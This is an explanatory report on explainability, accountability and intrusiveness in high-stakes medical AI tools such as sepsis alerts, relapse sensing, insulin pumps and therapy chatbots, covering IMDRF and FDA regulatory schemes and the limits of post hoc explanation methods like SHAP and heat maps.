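# Explainability, accountability and intrusiveness in high-stakes AI health tools

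## The tools and the three requirements

Explainability, accountability and limited intrusiveness are three requirements that clinicians, ethicists and designers commonly place on artificial intelligence (AI) tools whose errors could seriously harm a patient. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain and justify an outcome to others who can impose consequences. Intrusiveness is the extent to which a tool observes, interrupts or acts on a person. The requirement is to keep it as low as the tool's purpose allows.

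The first two requirements often appear together in the claim examined here, that a system able to seriously affect a patient's wellbeing needs an interpretable decision process and clear accountability. Interpretability is a stricter requirement than having some kind of explanation, because an interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation from input to output. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (2026) makes a current version of the claim for mental health. It argues that AI-driven interventions need transparent reasoning and clearly defined accountability structures, as well as accurate models and stable real-world performance, before they enter routine care.

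### How a model learns from patient records

A model is a procedure that turns facts about a patient into an output, such as a risk score. Experts wrote the rules for early medical software by hand, and many rule-based systems are still in use. Machine learning works from past examples instead, as Challen explains in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Developers collect old patient records with known outcomes. A training program compares a formula's outputs with what happened to each patient, adjusts the numbers in the formula to shrink the gap, and repeats this many times. The developers then run the finished formula on new patients.

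One of the simplest such formulas is logistic regression:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as age or heart rate, and each b is a weight set during training. A positive weight raises the predicted risk and a negative one lowers it, so a doctor can read the weights and object to any of them.

In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models on the records of pneumonia patients to predict who needed a hospital bed and who could safely go home. One model produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that this pattern was real in the records, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other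 patients. A hospital that followed the rule and sent asthmatic patients home would have denied them the treatment that had lowered their risk.

### Misses, false alarms and validation

Many of these models produce a score, and someone must choose the score at which an alert fires. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. A false alarm is an alert about a patient who does not have the condition and does not go on to develop it.

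An alert whose specificity sounds high can still produce far more false alarms than true ones. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) examined a widely used alert for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Sepsis developed in 1,049 of 31,951 hospitalisations across a network of three hospitals near Boston. At an alert threshold of 25, sensitivity was 62%, so the model flagged about 650 cases in advance and missed about 400. Specificity was 87.6%, so the model also flagged 12.4% of the 30,902 hospitalisations without sepsis, or roughly 3,800. Only 14.5% of the flagged patients went on to develop sepsis, about six false alerts for every true one. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the missed cases but add more false alarms.

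Even that figure may make the tool look better than it is, because it counts each hospitalisation once, while the model issues a new score every 15 minutes. When Tuttle and colleagues checked the predictions hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a clinician on the ward would experience.

Validation means testing a system's performance on patients whose records its developers did not use to build it. It matters because performance often drops in new settings. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, cite an eye-disease model that worked on scans from one make of machine and failed on those from another. The sepsis alert has a similar history. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released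 the first version in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, yet *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier outside research that found its sensitivity was 33% and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The second version does better, though unevenly. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems, all of which had first tuned the model on their own past patients. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, specificity ranged from 83% to 96%, and between 13% and 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. The score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could end up with a very different alert. The study was not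 designed to test whether the model saves lives.

### Why some models are black boxes

A black box is a model whose calculation people cannot follow, even when they know its inputs and outputs. Epic's first version was a form of logistic regression. The second is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. None of its 66 inputs has a single weight that a doctor could read, because the effect of a high heart rate, for example, may depend on the patient's age, blood count and other inputs. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums, are even harder to follow. An engineer can print out every number in one and still not know why a given patient scored 80.

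Secrecy, like complexity, can keep a hospital from knowing how a tool works. Both Epic versions are proprietary, and a hospital cannot check even a simple formula if the vendor withholds it. Disclosure would solve that problem, but it would not make a complex model easier to understand.

Hospitals tolerate black boxes because they often perform better. Wong and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's model outperformed the first at every site and every threshold, although Epic had also corrected flaws in the first version's design, so complexity may not explain all of the improvement. In the pneumonia project, the most accurate model was a neural network. On one set of records it scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, where the score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. The project's researchers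 chose logistic regression anyway. They assumed the network had also learned the asthma pattern, which they knew ways to repair, but according to Caruana and colleagues they worried about patterns nobody had spotted. For instance, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, the network might have marked them as safe to send home.

### Four tools

The hospital sepsis alert uses data from the electronic record, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Epic's version gives a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's threshold prompts the clinician to consider treatment. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes a different arrangement, Sepsis Watch, which Duke University's hospital built. A nurse watches the risk scores on an iPad and telephones the emergency physician, who decides what to do. A missed case can delay antibiotics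 and fluids while the patient deteriorates. False alarms use up the staff's limited attention. An earlier alert at Duke fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications.

Phone and wearable sensing aims to warn of a relapse in serious mental illness. The case for it is that changes can appear weeks beforehand. *Passive Mobile Self-tracking of Mental Health by Veterans With Serious Mental Illness* cites a finding that 75% of families notice changes two to four weeks before a relapse. In *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, an app called mindLAMP collected location, movement, screen use and survey answers from participants in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal for up to a year. The output is a flag on unusual behaviour, which a clinician and possibly the patient would see. Anomalies were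 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as in periods without one. That is a real signal, but the researchers ran the model after the fact, and the ratio does not show how many of a clinic's warnings would be false. A review of the field, *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring*, found that some models beat chance but none was highly accurate.

Here too, both missed relapses and false warnings can do harm. Repeated relapses can lead to treatment resistance and lasting impairment, and *Trajectories and changes in individual items of positive and negative syndrome scale* puts the share of people with schizophrenia who eventually die by suicide at 4.9%. A false warning can frighten a patient or lead to unnecessary medication. Monitoring itself may also do harm. In EMPOWER, a 73-patient trial of an app that tracks early warning signs, researchers recorded 29 adverse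 events and linked 13 of them to the app, according to *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis*.

Automated insulin delivery serves people with diabetes, chiefly type 1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm computes a dose, and a pump delivers it. Engineers call this a closed-loop system because it runs without waiting for a person. The wearer can see the readings on a screen, and a clinician may review them weeks later, but nobody approves each dose. Too much insulin can cause confusion, seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets glucose rise and, over some hours, can cause a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In 2019 Challen and colleagues still described insulin pumps directly controlled by AI algorithms as belonging to the distant future. Closed-loop pumps were already on sale by then, but they used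 control formulas that engineers had designed rather than ones learned from patient records.

The therapy chatbot replies to whatever a person types, and that person reads the reply at once, usually alone. It runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to produce plausible continuations. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) reports that such chatbots can help people in acute distress, but also that users in interview studies had little understanding of how the replies are produced. A bad reply can miss a hint of suicide, agree with a delusion or encourage someone to stop taking a medicine.

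Some developers have a clinician oversee the chatbot's conversations, a safeguard that general-purpose chatbots lack. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes a coaching chatbot for use between therapy sessions, with a second language model that screens every conversation for signs of danger. If it detects a serious one, the system pauses the chat, displays crisis resources and notifies the patient's own provider, who can read the conversations and switch the tool off.

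### Where the claim came from

The demand for explanation is about as old as medical AI. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics by chaining hand-written rules. A retrospective chapter by the project's members, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, traces its explanations to a debugging command that displayed the rule in use. The team translated the rules into English so that physicians could read them, and later let the user type WHY repeatedly to move up the chain of reasoning. The chapter also makes an argument still used today, that physicians must understand why a recommendation is appropriate because they bear moral and legal responsibility for what they do. MYCIN could meet that standard fairly easily because it displayed the same rules it used to reach its recommendations.

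Physicians seemed to agree. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 of them to rate, from −2 to +2, what a computer consultant should be able to do. Explaining its decisions came first, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. Few could have worked with such a system, so their ratings reflect what they expected to want from one.

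Machine learning made the demand for explanation harder to meet, and by 2019 that demand had become part of a wider safety agenda. Challen and colleagues listed several hazards, including mismatched training data, clinicians' tendency to stop checking a machine that is usually right, and black-box decision-making, which makes error and bias harder to detect. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, connected opacity to accountability. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have enough control over it and understand it well enough, and an opaque system that recommends sepsis treatment weakens both conditions for the clinician who follows it. They proposed holding developers and safety engineers accountable too and continuing to reassess safety after deployment, but they did not insist on an interpretable model. For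 mental health tools, *Intelligent interactive technologies for mental health and well-being* (2021) did ask that users as well as doctors be able to understand them.

The builders of Sepsis Watch had by then taken the opposite approach. They tell clinicians in a fact sheet that "the model is not interpretable". Sendak and colleagues point out that physicians rely every day on laboratory tests without being able to describe how they work, and that experts do not fully understand sepsis itself. They tried to earn trust by testing the tool on local patients and involving frontline staff in its design. For accountability, they registered a clinical trial in advance, appointed an outside safety board and discussed switching the system off if it brought no improvement. They were describing their own product, and the trial results were not yet available.

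## Monitoring tools and tools that act on patients

In Sepsis Watch, a nurse and then a physician review the model's score before it affects the patient's care, whereas an insulin pump delivers the dose it calculates without anyone reviewing it first. This difference is the reason to separate monitoring tools from tools that act on patients before asking what explanations each kind should have to provide and who should be accountable for it.

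A monitoring tool observes a patient and informs a clinician, who decides what to do. An intervention is an output that changes a patient's body, mind, treatment or liberty without a clinician first deciding on it. Four questions do the sorting:

1. Who receives the output?
2. Who carries out the action that follows?
3. How long does a person have to stop it?
4. Can anyone undo it afterwards?

Whether a tool monitors patients or acts on them depends on who receives its output and who acts on it. The harm a wrong output can do before someone corrects it depends partly on how much time is available and whether the action can be undone.

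| Tool | Who receives the output | Who carries out the action | Time to stop it | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Nurse or physician | The clinician who orders antibiotics and fluids | Until treatment starts, while the patient may be getting worse | Staff can stop the drugs, but cannot recover time lost to a missed case |
| Relapse sensing | Clinician, possibly the patient | The clinician who calls the patient or changes a medicine | Days, sometimes weeks | Mostly, though a needless hospital stay can do lasting harm |
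| Automated insulin delivery | The pump | The pump | Minutes, if the wearer notices | Nobody can withdraw the insulin, though sugar can counteract it |
| Therapy chatbot | The patient | The chatbot, and then perhaps the patient | None before the reply appears | A later message can correct the reply, but the patient has already read it |

The tools also differ in what happens when nobody responds. If no one reads a sepsis alert, the patient's care goes on as before, whereas an insulin pump keeps dosing while its wearer sleeps.

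A single product can contain both kinds of tool. An automated insulin system sets doses and also stores readings that a clinician may review weeks later. It therefore makes more sense to classify each function separately than to classify the product as a whole.

### The regulators' grid and the autonomy scale

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, published a scheme for medical software in *Software as a Medical Device*. The scheme combines what people use the software's information for with how serious the patient's condition is.

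IMDRF distinguishes three uses of the information a tool provides. Information that will "treat or diagnose" leads to immediate or near-term action, for instance through a connected device that delivers therapy. Information that will "drive clinical management" guides the next test or treatment, including by picking up early signs of disease. Information that will "inform clinical management" does not lead to immediate or near-term action. IMDRF also classifies conditions by severity. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. A serious condition usually progresses moderately and leaves more time to act, while a non-serious one progresses slowly and predictably.

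| Use of the information | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs decisions | I | I | II |
| Drives the next test or treatment | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest potential impact on patients. The category depends about as much on how directly the software affects care as on how serious the condition is. Software that only informs decisions about a critical condition falls in Category II, as does software that treats a non-serious one.

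Under these definitions, a sepsis alert would be Category III because it looks for early signs of a critical condition. If the vendor claimed that it diagnosed sepsis, it would be Category IV. Relapse sensing would be Category II or III, depending on how urgent one considers an approaching relapse. A chatbot that treats a serious mental illness would be at least Category III, and could be Category IV because IMDRF counts a serious condition as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support.

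The insulin pump, the most direct of the four tools, is the only one the grid does not cover, because IMDRF left out software that controls a hardware device. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) covers software inside hardware and names varying degrees of autonomy as a source of risk. But it is a guide to describing such software and its risks, and it adds no new categories.

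Another limit of the grid is that it does not account for transparency. A product's category depends on what its manufacturer states it is for, so a black box and a readable formula with the same stated purpose belong in the same category, even though IMDRF accepts that transparency affects patient safety.

Autonomy scales rank machines by how much they do by themselves. In *Medical robotics* (2017), Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed six levels for medical robots. At level 0 a person controls every movement, and at level 1 the robot guides or steadies the person's hand. A level 2 robot performs a set task, such as a row of stitches, once someone starts it. A level 3 robot proposes plans, and a person chooses or approves one. At level 4 the robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision, and at level 5 it works without supervision.

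Reducing the four questions to a single level loses some information. An insulin pump could be level 2 because it does one narrow job, or level 4 because it chooses each dose without approval. The level also does not show whether anyone can reverse a mistake.

### Four criteria in American law

American law draws its line in a different place. In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate that software as one. The agency sets out its reading of the law in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

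1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements. A single glucose result from a laboratory is acceptable as an input, but the stream of readings from a glucose sensor is not.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, test results or the relevant clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. A list of options meets this criterion, whether or not the software ranks them. A specific output or directive does not.
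4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Criterion 4 is the closest the law comes to requiring explainability. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by giving a plain-language account of the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation. It also recommends showing clinicians relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing inputs. The agency applies these recommendations "regardless of the complexity of the software", and to proprietary products. It does not ask for an interpretable model, and it lists AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe.

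A general description may still not satisfy the FDA's Criterion 4. In one of the FDA's examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion partly because the clinician cannot learn which variables most influenced the recommendation.

Another example is software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. The FDA classes it as a device because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. A sepsis alert can be a monitoring tool, because a clinician decides what to do, and still legally be a medical device. The legal exemption covers advice that a professional has the means and time to check, so it does not cover every tool that leaves the decision to a professional.

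### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued it with a minor correction on January 29. One revision concerns software that offers a single recommendation. The law firm Frier Levitt notes that critics of the earlier policy thought it forced developers to add artificial choices where clinical guidelines pointed to one best option.

The FDA still holds that software recommending a single specific option fails Criterion 3. However, it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, this policy can now cover a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The change applies only to enforcement, so the legal definition of a device remains the same.

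The other revision concerns urgent decisions. The FDA used to treat support for time-critical decisions as a failure under Criterion 3. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain on the agency's behalf that it no longer considers urgency under Criterion 3 but still does under Criterion 4, because a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, which experiments discussed later in this report examine.

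Urgent tools fail Criterion 4, so they cannot benefit from the new policy on single recommendations. The FDA illustrates this with pairs of programs that differ only in urgency. The policy can apply to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke, but not to one that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. It can also apply to a program that assigns patients with chronic back pain to a care pathway, but not to one for acute back pain after an injury.

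The FDA gives no general cut-off in hours or days for what counts as time-critical. The term extends well beyond emergencies that unfold in minutes, since the FDA applies it to software that predicts a hospital stay for heart failure from daily readings. It is unclear whether the term would cover a warning of psychotic relapse several weeks ahead. A relapse app would probably fail Criterion 1 anyway if it analysed continuous sensor data, although the FDA accepts a program that uses a lung patient's average daily step count.

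### Software for patients and caregivers

Decision support for patients or caregivers cannot qualify for the exemption, because Criterion 3 of the statute covers only recommendations to health care professionals. There is also a practical reason for this limit, since the exemption is meant for readers who can judge the advice. In its examples, the FDA expects them to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind it. Most patients have no such training, and a patient alone at home may have nobody to ask.

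IMDRF applied similar reasoning when it moved software used by lay people without professional support from "serious" to "critical". But the FDA and IMDRF disagree about a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose, which they describe in almost the same words. The FDA says it supports time-critical decisions, while IMDRF put it in Category II because it considered treatment not normally time-critical. Under IMDRF's own rule on lay users, the program arguably belongs in Category III unless the patient has professional support.

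Regulators may not examine a product before it goes on sale, even if it counts as a device. The FDA has chosen not to enforce the device requirements for some software it considers low-risk. The Cures Act has a separate exclusion, listed by Faruq and Deoras, for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Two chatbots that give similar replies could face different rules if one company advertises help with depression and the other advertises general wellbeing.

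### Hard cases

#### An alert that leaves minutes to respond

Suppose a program reads a brain scan and reports whether a stroke comes from a clot or a bleed. A drug that dissolves clots can save brain tissue if the cause is a clot, but can kill the patient if it is a bleed. The program is still a monitoring tool by definition, because a physician orders the drug.

The value of the physician's decision depends on what they can do in the time available. A physician who can read the scan has a real chance of catching an error, but one who cannot, and has no colleague within reach, can do little except agree or delay. The IMDRF puts software of this kind in Category IV, and the FDA regulates it as a device. Both seem right, because the physician's approval is weak protection if there is no time to check.

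#### A false glucose reading

In November 2025 Abbott warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could give falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) attributed the problem to one production line. Its correction covered about 3 million sensors in the United States, around half of which had probably expired or been used. Worldwide, the company had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths potentially associated with the fault. Fifty-seven of the adverse events and none of the deaths were in the United States.

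According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, reported serious injuries had risen to 860 by January 7, 2026, while reported deaths remained at seven. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class. These reports do not prove that the fault caused each injury or death.

A wearer who sees a false low may eat extra carbohydrate, or skip or delay insulin. Either response raises glucose that may already be normal or high. Abbott advised wearers to check with a blood glucose meter when a reading did not match their symptoms. But the sensors are meant to replace blood tests in most treatment decisions, so many wearers would have had no second measurement to make them suspicious. The FDA also says wearers should go by trends and several readings in a row, but this helps little if a faulty sensor reads low for hours.

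A glucose sensor only measures, but its output meets the definition of an intervention when the wearer uses the reading to choose an insulin dose, because it then changes their treatment. No clinician decides on the dose, and the patient's choice depends on the accuracy of the reading. If the same sensor fed a closed-loop pump, a falsely low reading would make the pump withhold insulin without any decision by the patient.

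Explainability would have helped little here because the fault arose in manufacturing. A wearer who understood every step of the software's calculation would still have had the wrong reading. A second measurement could have exposed the error.

#### A risk flag that sends police to a home

Suppose a relapse-sensing app flags a patient and the clinic asks police to visit. If a clinician reviews the flag and makes the request, the app is a monitoring tool, however frightening the visit is. If the clinic's system automatically sends every flag to the police, a flag from the same model, with the same accuracy, is an intervention because it affects the patient's liberty without a clinician's decision.

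The case also exposes a gap in the formal schemes. IMDRF measures the seriousness of a situation by its effects on health, so a forced entry or a night in custody would not count unless it also harmed the patient's health. Nobody can undo such a visit, which is a strong reason to have a clinician review the flag before anyone acts on it, even when the flag is fairly reliable. The previous section gave little reason to think that relapse flags are that reliable.

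#### A chatbot that acts only through words

A therapy chatbot arguably treats patients rather than just informing them, even though it gives no drug and moves no equipment. Psychotherapy also works largely through words, and few people would deny that it is treatment. IMDRF already counts sound alone as treatment in some cases. Its Category III examples include software that plays sounds to relieve tinnitus and an app that plays a tone to wake a sleeper who has stopped breathing.

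The chatbot is an intervention because it composes its reply to a particular person's message, at a moment when that person may be in crisis. A self-help book also reaches its reader with no clinician in between, but it is not written in response to that reader. Supervision can reduce the problem but not remove it, because even with the coaching chatbot described earlier, the provider reads the conversation only after the patient does.

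### Should requirements tighten as tools act more directly?

Many people find it natural that a tool should meet stricter requirements the more directly it acts on a patient. The main argument is about lost chances to catch a mistake. If clinicians check a tool's outputs, then:

errors that reach patients = wrong outputs × (1 − share of wrong outputs that clinicians catch)

Suppose a tool gives 10 wrong outputs in every 1,000. If clinicians catch seven, three reach patients. Without clinicians, all 10 do, unless the patient notices. An automatic tool would have to cut its errors to three per 1,000 to be as safe, assuming each error does the same harm. Where the harm is irreversible, there is a case for requiring an even lower error rate.

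Stricter requirements for a tool don't have to include more explanation at the moment it acts. A reason attached to each dose from an insulin pump is useless to a sleeping wearer, who would benefit more from a dose cap and an alarm. Explanations can help most during care when someone has time to read them and the power to reject what the tool suggests, which is usually the case with monitoring tools. After something has gone wrong, investigators may still need a record of how the pump calculated a dose.

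The objection to the rule is that a monitor whose output clinicians always follow is in practice an intervention. If clinicians catch none of the 10 wrong outputs in the example, all 10 reach patients, just as they would with no clinician present. A manufacturer could then meet the lighter requirements by putting a doctor's name on the decision, without making anyone safer. A monitor can also cause harm by failing to raise an alert. The FDA notes that automation bias includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt, so a ward that relies on its sepsis alert may look less carefully at patients who have not triggered it.

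This objection can be answered partly by noting that obedience varies and hospitals can measure it. Staff at Duke, for example, cancelled most of the notifications from their earlier sepsis alert. The best measure of obedience is how often clinicians depart from a tool's advice when it is wrong. A high overall rate of agreement would not prove obedience, because clinicians should agree with a tool when it is right. A hospital can also help clinicians catch more of a tool's errors by allowing more time or requiring a second test, whereas a closed-loop system has no clinician's check to improve.

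The objection is still right about how the formal schemes classify tools. Both IMDRF's categories and the FDA's criteria depend heavily on what the manufacturer intends, which doesn't show how tired clinicians use a tool in the middle of the night. If a hospital finds that its staff catch almost none of a tool's errors, it should hold that tool to the standard for an intervention, regardless of how the tool is labelled.

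## What explainability means and what current methods deliver

Clinicians catch more of a tool's errors when they have a way to tell which outputs to doubt, and explanations are supposed to help with that. A person can follow the calculations of an interpretable model, so the model serves as its own explanation. For black-box models, developers add a separate method that explains the output afterwards, and that explanation may be wrong even when the output is right.

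### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

Researchers call such an added account a post hoc explanation. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Developers train a second, simpler model to imitate the black box, using the black box's outputs rather than patient outcomes as training data. The black box continues to make the predictions.

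An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that a black box with a completely faithful simple explanation would no longer be a black box. A simple explanation of a black box can therefore only approximate the model. Explanations are stable if they stay similar across similar inputs or repeated runs on the same input. A reader can find an explanation convincing even if it is neither faithful nor stable.

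Babic and colleagues use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression of knowing how a black box works. They accept that researchers can use rough explanations to generate ideas to test. They worry about a doctor who assumes that the black box reached its output in the same way as the model built to imitate it.

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, for instance by listing the inputs that matter most across all patients. A local explanation covers one output, such as a patient's score of 80. A doctor may learn little about one patient from a correct global explanation, because an input that matters a lot on average may have hardly affected that patient's score.

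### What clinicians, patients and auditors need

A short local explanation is most useful to a clinician responding to a sepsis alert, who has little time and is concerned with one patient, because the clinician can compare it with that patient's chart. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* suggests that physicians may benefit from contrastive explanations, which give the most influential facts and the values that would have changed the result.

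*The IHI Rochester Report 2022 on Healthcare Informatics Research* recommends that explanations for patients require no clinical knowledge and suit the reader's general literacy. But many patients also want to know what would lower their risk, which most prediction models cannot identify because they learn which facts occur together in old records rather than what causes what. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, go further and argue that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests.

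An auditor checking a tool for a hospital or regulator usually needs a global explanation to find out whether the model relies on something it shouldn't and whether it works worse for some groups. After a patient has been harmed, the auditor also needs an exact record, rather than an approximation, of how the model reached its output in that case.

### A sepsis formula that anyone can check

A hypothetical logistic regression has three inputs, each counted as 1 if the sign is present and 0 if it is absent. Lactate often builds up in the blood during severe illness.

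log-odds of sepsis = −4 + 1.2 (high lactate) + 0.9 (fever) + 1.1 (low blood pressure)

The odds are the probability of sepsis divided by the probability of no sepsis, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For a patient with all three signs, the sum is −0.8, which converts to a risk of 1 / (1 + e^0.8), or 31%. Without high lactate, the sum is −2.0 and the risk is 12%.

The formula is a global explanation, and the patient's sum is a local one. The drop from 31% to 12% is a contrastive explanation. All three are faithful because they come from the calculation that produced the output.

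People can still misread the formula. High lactate always multiplies the odds by 3.3, but its effect in percentage points depends on the other signs. It adds 19 points for a patient with both other signs but only about 4 for a patient with neither. The weight also does not show that lowering lactate would prevent sepsis.

The weights may be unreliable. Markus, Kors and colleagues tested prediction models on real health records in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care*. They found that the models were unstable in which variables they included and in whether a variable raised or lowered the risk. So even a doctor who knows exactly how a model used a fact can be wrong to call it a risk factor.

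### What the asthma rule revealed

The pneumonia project's asthma rule is the best-known example of a readable model exposing a dangerous pattern. Because people could read the rule, they could question it and trace it to the intensive care that asthmatic patients had received.

An ordinary accuracy test would probably have missed the problem, because the rule would have made the predictions more accurate if the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The model predicted who would die under existing care, but the hospital wanted to know who could safely go home.

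The discovery required both reading the model and knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A misleading rule that sounded medically sensible might have gone unchallenged.

A readable model can also be easier to repair, though deleting a bad rule may not be enough. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, using an explainable boosting machine that identified people who had already had a heart attack. This type of model gives each input its own curve, adds terms for some pairs of inputs, and sums the results. People can inspect every curve.

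At a single threshold, the model detected 89% of the men's heart attacks but only 75% of the women's. Removing every term that involved sex reduced the average gap from about 13 percentage points to 4. Some gap remained because other inputs still carried some of the same information. A further adjustment reduced it to 1 point. Separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even for a black box, but the readable model had the advantage of showing where the gap came from. In the pneumonia case, deleting the asthma rule might similarly have left the pattern in place if the records also listed inhalers, which can indicate asthma.

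### Shapley values

A Shapley value is an input's share of the credit for a model's output. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the changes for each input.

Here are the outputs of an invented black box with two inputs, next to those of a different model.

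| Signs present | Risk from the black box | Risk from the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| High lactate only | 10% | 30% |
| Low blood pressure only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

When a patient has both signs, the first one added doesn't change the black box's output, and the second raises it by 40 percentage points. Averaged over the two possible orders, lactate and blood pressure each contribute 20 points, which together account for the rise from 10% to 50%.

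The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that neither sign raises the estimated risk on its own. In the other model, each sign also gets 20 points of credit, and each does add 20 points by itself. A clinician who saw only the credits could not tell the two models apart. If the lactate result turned out to be a laboratory error, the clinician might expect the risk to fall to 30%, but the black box's estimate would fall to 10%.

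Two inputs can be added in only two orders, but the 66 inputs of Epic's sepsis model can be added in far too many to try one by one. Software such as SHAP, the best-known program for this purpose, therefore uses shortcuts or estimates. Some versions replace inputs treated as absent with values from other patients, which can create combinations that no real patient would have. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that SHAP is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation and recommend excluding these unrealistic combinations from the calculation.

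The choice of method matters too. LIME, a common alternative, makes small changes to one patient's data, records how the black-box model responds, and fits a simple formula to the responses. Markus and colleagues found that different methods of ranking inputs produced different explanations on health records. When a hospital shows its staff one ranking, they may therefore not know that it depends on the hospital's choice of method.

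### Heat maps on medical images

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. One method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. On a chest X-ray, a doctor would hope to see the colour over the diseased part of the lung.

Heat maps are most informative when they highlight part of an image that should be irrelevant. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Heat maps showed that many relied on irrelevant features, including the marker identifying a portable scanner. Staff tend to use portable scanners for sicker patients, so the marker helped predict bad outcomes without showing anything about the lungs.

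*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists similar false clues in cancer images, such as surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts. It warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when a map happens to match what a doctor expects. Colour over a tumour shows where the influential pixels are, but not whether the model responded to the tumour's shape, its brightness or a scanner artefact in the same place.

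Explanations can also be unstable. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias*, a 2026 review that covers heat maps on heart tracings, background noise or slight electrode movement can drastically shift the highlighted area while the prediction stays the same. Neither review reports a new experiment, so they show that these failures occur but not how often.

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) objects to relying on such explanations for individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the objection, explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but a user often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single case makes sense and falls back on intuition. The COVID-19 example fits this objection, since a pattern across many images is much stronger evidence that a model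 is relying on a false clue than one odd map is.

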